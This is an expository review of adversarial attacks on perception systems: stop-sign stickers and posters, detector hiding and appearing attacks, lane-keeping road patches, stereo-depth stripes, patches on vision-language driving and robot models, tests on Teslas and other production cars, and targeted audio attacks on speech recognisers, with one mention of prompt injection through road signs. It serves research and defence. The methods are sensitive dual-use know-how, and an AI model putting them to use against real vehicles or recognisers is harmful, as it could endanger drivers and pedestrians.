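A car records many images of a sign as it approaches, and an attack that works in a few of them may not matter. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, made this objection after testing older attacks, designed for a single digital image. They printed altered stop signs on ordinary paper, photographed them from two distances and ran a detector called YOLO on the photographs. It found a stop sign this often:

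| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| One step along the gradient's sign | 57% | 29% |
| Many small steps | 29% | 27% |
| Search of Szegedy and colleagues | 34% | 33% |

The strongest attack more than halved the detection rate from close up and had almost no effect from further away. However, the detector missed most of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so there were few detections left for an attack to prevent. When the researchers computed a one-step attack on a sign classifier instead, the pattern was coarser and worked better from further away. It reduced the detection rate from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres, but only from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres.

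In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), Lu and colleagues then ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on Eykholt and colleagues' original photographs and videos of signs altered with stickers and posters. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

They attribute this to the cropping. Cutting a sign out of the image and resizing it to 32 by 32 pixels removes most of the effect of distance and angle before classification. A detector has to find the sign itself, and it draws its boxes imprecisely, so the pattern can end up anywhere within the box. It can also use the surroundings as evidence. They argue that an attack on a road-sign classifier is no particular threat in itself, because no car receives neatly cropped pictures of signs.

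The criticism of the cropping is sound, but the experiment was too narrow to show whether detectors can resist attack in general. Eykholt and colleagues had computed their patterns on two small classifiers, so the patterns may have failed on YOLO simply because they did not transfer to it. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet produced evidence of a physical example that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

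### Attacks designed for detectors

That evidence came within two months. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including with physical objects, but needed large perturbations. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted their own method so that a single pattern worked at different sizes and positions in the image. In this hiding attack, a poster made YOLO miss the stop sign in 85.6% of video frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors, and stickers did so in 85% and 63.5%. The poster also transferred to Faster R-CNN, which missed the sign in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors.

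Chen and colleagues compared targeted and non-targeted signs on Faster R-CNN, again with full access to the model. They photographed the signs from 15 positions and filmed while driving towards them across a car park at 5 to 15 mph. A real stop sign stood next to each printed one, and the detector found the real sign in every frame.

| Goal of the printed sign | Target in photographs | Any error in photographs | Target in video | Nothing detected in video |
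|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 87% | 93% | 47% | 53% |
| "Sports ball" | 40% | 93% | 36% | 64% |
| Any error | – | 73% | – | 98% |

In more than 1,200 frames across the three videos, the detector reported the altered sign as a stop sign once. Even with the targeted signs, the detector reported nothing in more than half of the frames, so they worked mostly as hiding attacks. The non-targeted sign was less successful in the photographs than the two targeted ones. Any targeted success also counts as a non-targeted one, so the search had evidently not found the best non-targeted pattern.

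The signs transferred unevenly to other detectors. Six of the seven tested still detected a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the non-targeted sign. The "person" sign transferred better, and three of the seven detected a stop sign in at most four of its photographs. Chen and colleagues also note that the detector they attacked was a ready-made model with everyday classes such as sports balls, and that a system built for safety probably wouldn't use it.

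*Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) extended the range of physical attacks, reporting success rates of up to 92.4% for hiding and appearing attacks at distances from 1 to 25 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees to either side. The original claim that moving cameras defeat physical attacks no longer holds for detectors the attacker can study.

### From a missed detection to a missed stop

A detector's errors matter only if they change what the car does. A tracker links the objects detected in successive frames. It starts following an object once the detector has reported it for several frames in a row, and drops it once it has been missing for several in a row. The planner uses the tracked objects to choose a path and speed, and the controller turns these into steering and braking.

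The tracker keeps an object in its record when the detector misses it for a few frames. Suppose an attack has a 60% chance of hiding a stop sign in each frame, independently of the others. If the tracker drops objects after five missed frames in a row, the chance that the attack hides the sign throughout any given run of five frames is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If it drops them only after 40 missed frames, the chance for a run of 40 is about one in a billion. With a success rate of 98% per frame, these chances rise to about 90% and 45%.

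An attacker must also either keep the tracker from finding the sign at all or make it lose the sign before the car is within its stopping distance. That distance is v² ÷ 2a for a car travelling at speed v and braking at a rate a. With hard braking of 6 metres per second squared, it is about 10 metres from 25 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. In Eykholt and colleagues' stationary tests, only one of the 15 positions, at 40 feet (12 metres), was beyond the stopping distance from 25 mph, so by this measure the other 14 were too close to matter at that speed. Their drive-by tests covered more of the relevant range.

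Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested attacks from the printed sign through to the simulated car's driving. They printed full-size stop signs with attacks from earlier papers, filmed them along a road from 45 metres away down to 4, and recorded how often each of four detectors found the sign at each distance. A driving simulator then randomly dropped detections to match these rates. The simulated car used a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and speed control from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

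The attacks hid the stop sign from the detectors 45% of the time on average, and the most effective attack hid it 71% of the time. Yet the car never ran a stop sign in ten runs per attack at each of three speeds (25, 30 and 35 mph), because the tracker always registered the sign in time.

The 71% overstates how well that attack worked. It is an average over nine distance ranges, and in the five beyond 20 metres, the detector never found the unaltered sign either. In the four closer ranges, the attack hid the sign about 35% of the time, and between 10 and 20 metres the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

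Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the car. At constant speed, the number of frames in which a sign appears s pixels wide is proportional to 1/s², so most frames show a small sign. Earlier attacks had given every size equal weight. The new versions matched the real proportions and concentrated on the stretch of road where hiding the sign could still prevent a stop. The share of runs in which the car passed the stop line rose sharply:

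| Detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten runs, but the pattern makes sense because a faster car has to start braking further from the sign, where the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide. At 25 mph, the attack has to keep working until the car is about 10 metres from the sign.

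The original attacks' zero violation rates also depend on the car's settings. In a further test at 35 mph, one of these attacks caused violations in half of the runs when the tracker dropped objects quickly and the car braked gently. Across six combinations of tracker and braking rate, its violation rate averaged 18%, compared with 98% for the redesigned version.

The same approach worked on pedestrians. A simulated car hit a person in 47% of runs when their T-shirt had an earlier pattern designed to hide the wearer, and in 82% when it had a redesigned pattern. The tests didn't compare either pattern with an ordinary T-shirt, so they don't show how many of the collisions the patterns caused.

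Tests of a single component can therefore overstate or understate the risk to the whole driving system. High error rates on single images caused no violations in the main test, but a modest change in where the errors fell caused many. However, the cars and roads were simulated, and the attackers had designed the patterns for detectors they could inspect.

### What each kind of error does

An attacker gains little by choosing which wrong label a classifier gives a stop sign. Whether the sign is classified as a speed limit, classified as a clock or missed entirely, it won't prompt the car to stop. Eykholt and colleagues reported non-targeted success rates for this reason. A false "speed limit 45" would add to the danger only if the car also sped up.

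The choice matters much more with a speed-limit sign. Reading 80 as 70 is a small error, while reading 30 as 80 could be deadly, and both count as non-targeted successes. Similar signs seem to be the easiest to confuse. In 9 of the 12 photographs that the German classifier labelled "speed limit 80", its second-ranked label was "speed limit 70" or "speed limit 100". A non-targeted attack on a speed-limit sign might therefore often produce a neighbouring limit.

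A targeted attack can make a car stop where other drivers don't expect it. Eykholt and colleagues altered the arrow on a right-turn warning sign so that their classifier for US signs would label it "stop", which it did from 11 of 15 positions. From the other four, it mislabeled the sign as "yield" or "added lane", which would not have made a car stop.

Attackers can also create false signs where there is no real one. In results they called preliminary, Eykholt and colleagues got a detector to report stop signs where they had only put up stickers. Tracking protects less against false signs than against hidden ones. One tracker that Wang and colleagues tested starts following an object after four consecutive detections but drops it only after 40 consecutive misses. A false sign detected in 60% of frames has a 13% chance of being detected in any given four consecutive frames, and once the tracker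 is following it, occasional detections are enough to keep it there. The harder part for the attacker is getting the detector to report the intended class.

### Road patches and lane keeping

A lane-keeping system finds the lane lines in the camera image and steers towards the middle. It outputs a curve rather than a label, so an attacker has to bend the curve. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) calculate that a single wrong frame would move the car only 0.3 millimetres sideways at 45 mph, because of limits on how fast the steering can turn. The errors have to continue for many frames and push the car the same way, so the attack is targeted in the sense that the attacker chooses a direction.

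Sato and colleagues attacked OpenPilot's lane keeping with a patch that looks like a dirty road repair and leaves the real lane lines visible. They counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, their figure for a driver's average reaction time. In 80 scenarios based on recordings of real drives, the patch succeeded at least 97.5% of the time, taking less than a second on average.

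Each steering error caused by the patch changes what the camera records next, so the paper's method also simulates how the car moves in response. Ordinary averaging over viewpoints treats them as independent of the attack. With a patch 12 metres long, the paper's method worked in 66% of scenarios, while ordinary averaging never worked. With a 36-metre patch, the paper's method worked in 100% of scenarios and ordinary averaging in 50%.

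They tested the remaining steps separately:

- **From print to steering:** They printed the road and patch at 1:12 scale and pointed OpenPilot's own camera at them. The system steered 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees they had planned, against 0.9 degrees to the right without the patch. The effect held under 12 lighting conditions.
- **From steering to collision:** In a simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck every time, from 18 starting positions. This patch was 70 metres long.
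- **In a real car:** A Toyota Camry running OpenPilot at about 28 mph hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten trials, and in none of ten trials without the attack. Its automatic emergency braking never activated. The collision warning sounded in five of the trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact.

In the real-car test, the researchers fed the car lane-detection errors recorded in the simulator instead of placing a patch on the road. The test therefore shows how such errors affect a car, but not that a printed patch would cause them at full scale. The researchers acknowledge that they never tested the whole attack, from the patch to the car's response, in a single experiment, partly because they had no private track on which to lay a patch.

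The attack also relied on full knowledge of one system. Patches transferred between three versions of OpenPilot's lane detector 63% of the time on average, but all three come from the same developer.

### Stripes that change the distance

Some driving systems measure distance with two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears at different positions in the two images, and the difference, called the disparity, gives the depth:

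depth = focal length × distance between the cameras ÷ disparity

The system has to work out which points in the two images match. A repeating pattern makes this ambiguous, because each stripe looks like the next. If the cameras are 12 centimetres apart and have a focal length of 700 pixels, an object 12 metres away has a disparity of 7 pixels. If the object has stripes that repeat every 3 pixels, a disparity of 10 or 4 pixels fits just as well, which would put the object at 8.4 or 21 metres.

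Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, turned this ambiguity into an attack that needs no adversarial optimisation. By adjusting simple repeating patterns, they could make obstacles appear to a commercial stereo camera, the ZED2, up to 20 metres further away or up to 12 metres closer than they were. Two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that also used lidar (distance measurement by laser) had similar weaknesses.

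The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it seem closer. Half a second of exposure to the pattern was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous-driving framework. The researchers also showed that the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h in CARLA, a driving simulator.

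This lets the attacker choose the kind of error, as in a targeted attack, although it is not quite an adversarial example in the usual sense because two of the affected algorithms were never trained. Making a vehicle seem closer can cause needless braking and risk a collision from behind, while making it seem further away could delay necessary braking. Ordinary objects such as striped fences can cause the same errors by accident.

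Not every repeating pattern works. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a plain repeated pattern on a small patch barely affected the depth estimate, which was 7.1 metres for an object 7 metres away. Bhupathiraju and colleagues attribute the effect they found to how the cameras sample pixels and how the pair is calibrated, so the spacing of the pattern probably matters. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) instead optimised a pattern to make an object's estimated depth blend into its surroundings.

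### Driving and robot models that use language

Newer experimental systems combine several of these stages in one model. A vision-language driving model takes camera images and produces driving decisions, often with an explanation in words. It may have no separate tracker to filter out brief errors, but a patch still has to influence enough decisions to change the car's path.

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) tests patches in CARLA on several open-source driving systems built on vision-language models. The tests are closed-loop, meaning each decision moves the car and changes the next image. In one scenario, the patch is meant to stop the system from noticing a pedestrian at a crossing, and in the other, to manipulate the steering on a motorway. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*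 (2026) examines whether patches made for one such system also work on another. An attacker without access to the car's model would depend on this.

Attacks on robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements, can also aim to cause either any failure or a chosen one. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, made a non-targeted patch using only the first part of a robot's task. The patch stayed the same for the rest of the task and substantially reduced success rates in simulation and on real robots. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) also describes a non-targeted attack, which uses a patterned ball that the attacker designs from the model's outputs alone.

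The attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) aims to cause a particular action whenever the patch is in view. In *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), the same printed patch is meant to work on several robot models, and the attacker positions it to choose which object the robot fails to handle.

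## Driving: tests on cars sold to the public

Outsiders who test a production car usually cannot inspect its software, so they compute an attack on a substitute model or find one by trial and error. They then drive past the altered sign and watch what the car displays or does. In the largest such test, published hiding attacks, which try to stop a car from detecting a real sign, mostly failed. A newer appearing attack, which makes a car detect a sign that isn't there, nearly always worked, but its designers tried it on only two cars. The difference may be partly because many cars store a sign in memory once they detect it.

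### Wipers and lane markings on a Tesla

Each early demonstration targeted one manufacturer's cars. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes attacks on a Model S and its driver-assistance system, Autopilot. The lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, had already broken into the car's computer, so it could feed its own images to the neural networks and read their outputs. It still treated the networks as a black box.

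One network gives each camera image a "rainy score", and the wipers start if the score is high enough. Every query took at least a second, which made the usual ways of estimating a gradient too slow. The researchers instead started with 50 random noise patterns and repeatedly moved each one towards the best patterns found so far. This raised one image's score from 0.01 to 0.82, with a change people could hardly see, and the wipers started. They also triggered the wipers by showing a computer-generated texture on a television in front of the car. Tesla replied that drivers would never face this situation and that it was not a safety issue.

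The lane tests are more relevant to safety. Tencent Keen Security Lab first tried to hide a lane line. Patches around the line removed it from the car's display, but the researchers expected a driver to notice even the smallest change that worked. They suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines, which would make real lines hard to hide.

Such training might also make a network accept a few fragments as a line, so the lab tried the opposite attack. Three small squares painted into a camera image created a false lane. On the road, a few small stickers at an intersection led the self-steering car into the oncoming lane. Creating a lane was therefore easier than hiding one. The lab does not say how many trials it ran, so the test shows that the attack was possible but not how reliable it was. Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), several of them members of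 the lab, continued the work on lane detection in *Too Good to Be Safe*.

Tesla replied that a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to do so. It did not mention any change to lane recognition. According to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, the company praised the work but said it did not qualify for a reward under its bug bounty programme. Tesla had already fixed another flaw in the report, which let the lab steer the car with a gamepad through ordinary hacking rather than an adversarial example.

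### A 35 mph sign read as 85

In February 2020, the security company McAfee published a test of two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both read speed-limit signs with a camera system from Mobileye, a large supplier of driver-assistance technology. McAfee's researchers first made stickers that caused their own classifier, connected to a webcam, to read a 35 mph sign as 45. When they put stickers on a sign in front of the Teslas, the cars read it as 85 mph.

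They then removed stickers to see how few would do. A single piece of black tape about two inches long, extending the middle bar of the 3, still made the camera read 85. On these cars, a driver could double-tap a lever to set the cruise control to the limit the camera had read. After a double tap, the car began accelerating towards 85 mph, and the tester braked well before it got there. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) reported that both cars "sped up 50 miles per hour", which goes further than McAfee's account.

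McAfee calls this a targeted misclassification. An attacker might choose this result, but the researchers don't seem to have been aiming for 85. Their published lab examples for this sign produced 45, and they arrived at the tape by removing stickers rather than by computing a pattern for 85.

It is also debatable whether the taped sign is an adversarial example. Mobileye argued that a person could misread it as 85 too. McAfee had already said that many people who saw the sign did not realise anyone had altered it. But someone who doesn't notice the alteration might still misread the number, and neither company reported testing what people read.

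McAfee informed both companies in the autumn of 2019, and neither planned to fix the cars already on the road. Mobileye said newer versions of its camera handled such signs, and a 2020 car with the latest version did resist the attack in what McAfee called very limited testing. Mobileye also told CBS News (*Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*) that it had designed the system to support human drivers, and that autonomous vehicles would also check their cameras against other data, such as maps. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016. McAfee described the work as "highly academic at this time".

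### Three hiding attacks on four car models

A successful attack on one old camera is weak evidence about other cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues made the first large-scale comparison in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They tested four car models from leading brands in the US. They estimated that these models' sign-recognition systems made up at least 33.2% of those sold in the country in 2023. To keep the cars anonymous, they listed five models, including one they had not tested.

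The researchers chose three published hiding attacks, including the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues and the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*. They computed each attack on two surrogates, the detectors YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign. With four cars, there were 48 possible combinations of car, attack, surrogate and sign. The study has 30, presumably because some of the cars don't read both kinds of sign. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times, at 5 mph on sunny afternoons.

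Two of the 30 combinations worked all three times, and the rest never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. Both successes hid a stop sign from the same car model. An attacker with no access to that car could have prepared them using published methods and freely available detectors, so the risk is real for some cars. But the attacks did not work on the other models or with the speed-limit sign.

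Three runs are too few to say much about any one combination, since an attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing all three. The 84 failures together are stronger evidence. If each of the 28 combinations had worked 10% of the time, the chance of 84 failures would be about one in 7,000.

The low speed may have made it harder to hide the sign. A car takes about 9 seconds to cover the last 20 metres before a sign at 5 mph and less than 2 seconds at 25 mph, so the slower car's camera gets about five times as many chances to recognise the sign. However, bright daylight might help a printed pattern as much as it helps the camera. The study doesn't show what would happen at ordinary road speeds, in rain or at night.

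The university's press release made the results sound more alarming. UC Irvine (2025) warned that such attacks can make cars ignore signs, brake suddenly or speed, and quoted a co-author as saying that the robotaxi company Waymo was providing more than 150,000 rides a week. However, 28 of the 30 combinations had failed, and the study covered only consumer cars.

### Signs that stay in memory

Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they had driven past it, even if the camera stopped detecting it on the way. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation. The trackers in the simulated drives of the previous section instead dropped a sign after a set number of missed frames. Remembering a sign by its position is sensible because a lorry can block the view for several seconds while the sign still applies.

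The memory affects the two kinds of attack in opposite ways. A hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign, because one detection is enough to store it. An appearing attack has to work only once. Suppose the car has n separate chances to detect the sign, and the attack works at each of them with probability p, independently of the others. The chances of success over the whole approach are:

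- **Hiding:** pⁿ
- **Appearing:** 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten chances, the results are:

| Success at each moment | Hiding succeeds overall | Appearing succeeds overall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost never | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost always |
| 99% | 90% | almost always |

This can reverse the usual order of difficulty. On a classifier alone, producing a chosen wrong answer is never easier than producing just any wrong answer. In a car with such a memory, an appearing attack that works 10% of the time at each moment succeeds more often overall than a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment.

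Treating the moments as independent is a simplification, because neighbouring video frames are very similar and an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. If ten moments amounted to only two independent ones, an attack with a 50% chance at each would succeed 25% of the time for hiding and 75% for appearing. If all ten were identical, both figures would be 50%. When the two attacks work equally well at each moment, hiding is never more likely to succeed than appearing, because hiding has to work at all ten moments and appearing at only one. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* proves a similar result, and finds that the difference between the two success rates can be 93.8 percentage points or more.

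The advantage also depends on how easily a car stores a sign. Suppose it does so only after three detections in a row. With ten independent moments and a 50% chance of success at each, an appearing attack then succeeds 51% of the time and a hiding attack 49%, so the advantage almost disappears. Such a rule would protect against false signs, but it would also make the car more likely to miss real ones.

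An attack that turns one sign into another, as on the Teslas, is somewhere in between. The car might read the true limit of 35 from one distance and the false 85 from another, in which case the attack succeeds only if the car keeps the false reading.

Memory cannot explain all 28 failures. Every attack also failed on the one car without it, and the car that missed the stop signs had it. The attacks on the car without memory most likely failed because patterns computed on YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN did not transfer to its detector. Wang and colleagues therefore describe memory as only one potential major factor. They also calculate that memory can make an attack's success rate per frame differ from its success rate against the whole system by about 50 percentage points.

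### Posters that a car takes for signs

If memory helps appearing attacks, they should work better on production cars. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested one such attack, DiffSign, in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. DiffSign is meant to produce a poster that people see as street art or a logo but a car detects as a road sign. An attacker could put it on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van without touching any real sign.

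DiffSign uses Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions. The attacker describes a stop sign but replaces its most recognisable part, for example by asking for a painted ghost instead of the word "STOP". The program then adjusts the generator's inputs to reduce the sum

similarity loss + λ × detection loss

The detection loss falls as the detector YOLO v5 becomes more confident that the picture contains a stop sign. The similarity loss falls as the picture more closely matches the words about the ghost, as measured by CLIP. The weight λ sets the balance between the two losses. Without the similarity loss, the generator often wrote "STOP" on the poster. Without the detection loss, the attack worked in less than 1% of digital tests, so a vague likeness to a road sign was not enough to fool the detector.

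The method exploits the fact that people rely more on a sign's text than detectors do. When Ma and colleagues removed the text from the description, 19% of people recognised the result as a stop sign, but the detector still did so 82% of the time. Removing the shape or the colour reduced the detector's rate further, to 62% and 69% respectively. In a separate study with 121 participants, 21% thought a DiffSign image contained a real sign of the intended type, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. The posters were less successful at looking ordinary, as only 41% of participants thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life, although two older attacks without readable text scored 12% and 18%.

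The researchers' two main success rates, 83.3% and 97%, measure different things. The 83.3% is the share of video frames in which YOLO v5 reported the intended sign when 60-centimetre posters were filmed outdoors from up to 30 metres away. The posters for a 5 km/h speed limit worked in at least 96% of frames in sun, under cloud and at night. The posters for a stop sign worked in 85% of frames in sun but only 48% at night. The attackers had full access to YOLO v5, but the stop-sign poster also worked on six other detectors, in 90% of frames on average.

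The 97% comes from tests on two production cars of different brands, which the researchers drove past the posters ten times per scenario. An observer in the back seat watched the displays, and a run counted as a success if the intended sign appeared. One car could not recognize stop signs, so these tests used the 5 km/h limit and a "Children Crossing" warning instead. After each run, the researchers moved the car away from the site to clear its memory.

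This is strong evidence that the posters can fool the sign recognition of some current cars. The researchers report no runs with an ordinary poster for comparison, but a car is unlikely to display a 5 km/h limit so consistently by accident. They also don't report whether either car slowed down, so the test covers only what the cars recognised.

They tested the driving response in a simulator, using the stop-sign poster. The simulated car made an unnecessary stop in all ten runs, but never stopped for posters from three older attacks. The researchers attribute this to detection range. The detector recognised the older posters only at short distances, too late to affect the car's decision, but recognised DiffSign's from much further away. So although a single detection may be enough to put a false sign in memory, it must come early enough for the car to act on it.

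### Why 6.67% and 97% are hard to compare

The two studies of production cars share two researchers, Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen, and DiffSign's tests adopted the earlier study's procedure for clearing a car's memory. Otherwise they differ in almost every respect:

| | Wang and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of attack | Hiding | Appearing |
| Cars | Four models | Two brands |
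| Signs | Stop, 25 mph | 5 km/h, "Children Crossing" |
| Attacks | Three older ones, by other teams | One new one, by the same team |
| Runs | Three per combination | Ten per scenario |
| A run succeeds if | the car never recognises the real sign | the car recognises the false sign |
| Success rate | 6.67% | 97% |

Memory would produce a difference in this direction, but it need not be the main cause. DiffSign transferred much better between detectors than older methods did, even when each frame was judged separately. In digital tests, an older appearing attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* worked 99% of the time on the detector it was developed on, but at most 20% of the time on seven others. DiffSign averaged 83% over the same eight detectors. An older appearing attack might therefore have failed on the production cars too, because a pattern that doesn't transfer at all wouldn't get even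 the one detection it needs.

The choice of cars could also matter. Ma and colleagues tested two models, and might have found one that resisted if they had tested four. They list the small number of cars and signs among the study's limitations. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run hiding and appearing attacks of similar quality on the same cars, including at least one without a memory for signs.

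### Tests in 2026

No test of adversarial examples on production cars or robotaxis seems to have appeared in 2026. Researchers have instead used smaller vehicles and photographs. *Beyond Crash* (2026) tested whether an attacker could steer a car in chosen directions, using a small robot car programmed to always go straight and a phone that displayed one patch after another. The "left" patch turned the steering an average of 20.5 degrees to the left, the "straight" patch brought it back to nearly zero, and the "right" patch turned it 13.1 degrees to the right. This is a targeted attack in which the target changes during the drive, but the robot is much simpler than a production car.

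*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) also reports tests of attacks on research vehicles. Autonomous Vehicle International describes adversarial speed-limit signs that look worn or damaged. Thirty-two people found them about as natural as real damaged signs, and the researchers printed and photographed some of the adversarial signs.

Another approach puts misleading text on signs, which the model treats as instructions. *Prompt Injection Via Road Signs* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of a study called CHAI, which used such signs to influence vision-language models, including one that controlled a real robotic vehicle. These signs are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because people can read them as easily as the model can.

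Results from consumer cars may not apply to robotaxis. A map that records the position of every stop sign, as Mobileye suggested, would help if an attacker hid a sign from the cameras. It would help less against false signs, because a robotaxi has to obey temporary signs that are not on its map.

People can stop a robotaxi without an adversarial example. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, reports that a man in Denver has been pulling in front of Waymo's cars and trapping them with ordinary traffic cones. The cars recognise the cones correctly and treat the area as closed.

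## Speech: experiments on recognisers whose workings are known

Researchers who know a speech recogniser's parameters can alter almost any recording so that it is transcribed as a sentence of their choice, as long as they feed the altered file directly into the recogniser. Targeted attacks played over the air, through a loudspeaker and into a microphone, need louder perturbations and usually succeed less often, and many listeners notice something odd. Non-targeted attacks, which only aim to cause errors, are easier, and some recent ones use a single sound to cause errors in many recordings.

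### From waveform to text

A recording is a list of numbers, often 16,000 per second, that trace the movement of the air. A recogniser cuts this list into short frames and measures how much energy each frame contains at each frequency. In many recognisers, a neural network then estimates which sound or letter each frame represents.

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked DeepSpeech, an open recogniser that uses 50 frames per second. For every frame, its network gives a probability to each of the 26 letters, the space and a "blank". To turn a sequence of these symbols into text, the recogniser merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. For example, "a a b blank blank b" becomes "abb".

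Many sequences produce the same text, so the probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all its sequences. Suppose a recording has two frames, and in each the network gives "a" a probability of 40% and the blank 60%. The most likely sequence is two blanks, which has a probability of 36% and produces no text. But three sequences ("a a", "a blank" and "blank a") produce the text "a", and their probabilities add up to 64%. A greedy decoder, which picks the most likely symbol in each frame, would output nothing, although "a" is the more likely text. Checking every text would take too long, so many recognisers use beam search, which tracks a limited number of promising candidates.

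Other recognisers have different designs. In Kaldi, an open toolkit, a network estimates the probabilities of speech sounds, and a separate search finds the most likely words using a dictionary and a model of which words tend to follow each other. Lingvo, from Google, and Whisper, from OpenAI, write the transcript piece by piece, basing each new piece on the audio and the text so far.

### Steering a sentence or spoiling it

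DeepSpeech is trained with the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which is −log of the probability it assigns to the correct text. As with images, non-targeted attackers raise this loss for the true text, and targeted attackers lower it for a text they choose. But a targeted attack on speech has to get a whole sequence right. If each word of a ten-word target came out correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, the full sentence would be correct only 35% of the time.

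A non-targeted attack needs only one wrong word, which is too low a bar to be useful. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, ran 1,000 unaltered recordings through Lingvo, and it transcribed only 58.6% of them without a mistake. By the strict definition, an attacker who did nothing would have succeeded on the other 41.4%. Researchers therefore usually measure how badly an attack spoils the transcript, using the word error rate:

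WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the correct text. If a recogniser transcribes "turn off the kitchen light" as "turn on the kitchen", it has substituted one of the five words and deleted another, so the error rate is 40%. Insertions can push the rate above 100%. Lingvo's rate on the unaltered recordings was 4.47%.

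Papers on targeted attacks often report a word error rate too, but they measure it against the attacker's sentence. A low rate then means that the recogniser's output nearly matched that sentence, and only 0% is a full success.

### The 2018 attack on DeepSpeech

For a recording x and a target text t, Carlini and Wagner searched for a perturbation δ that minimised

‖δ‖² + c × CTC loss(x + δ, t)

They also capped the loudness of δ, and lowered the cap each time they found a perturbation that worked. They measured loudness in decibels (dB) relative to the recording:

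20 × log₁₀(peak of the perturbation ÷ peak of the recording)

On this scale, −20 dB means that the perturbation's peak is a tenth as high as the recording's, and −40 dB means a hundredth.

They took 100 recordings and gave each one ten random wrong sentences as targets. The attack succeeded every time, at an average of −31 dB, which they compare to the difference between a person talking and the background noise in a quiet room. Some other goals needed louder or quieter perturbations:

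| Goal | Average loudness | Peak relative to the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen sentence, starting from speech | −31 dB | 1/35 |
| The same, but only for a greedy decoder | −38 dB | 1/80 |
| Chosen sentence, starting from classical music | −20 dB | 1/10 |
| Chosen text at 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 1/8 |
| No transcript at all | below −45 dB | less than 1/175 |

Making DeepSpeech transcribe nothing took the quietest perturbations. This is technically a targeted attack, since the attacker chooses an empty transcript, but it resembles the hiding attacks on object detectors. The ease of silencing speech also helps explain why long recordings seemed easier to alter than short ones. A long recording contains more sounds, so the attacker can silence the unwanted ones and keep those that nearly produce the target transcript, whereas a short recording requires the attacker to create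 new sounds.

A single step along the gradient's sign could make DeepSpeech mistranscribe a recording, but it was not effective at producing a chosen sentence. The loss on the chosen sentence fell at first, then levelled off well before the transcription matched it. Carlini and Wagner take this as early evidence that speech recognisers behave less linearly than image classifiers.

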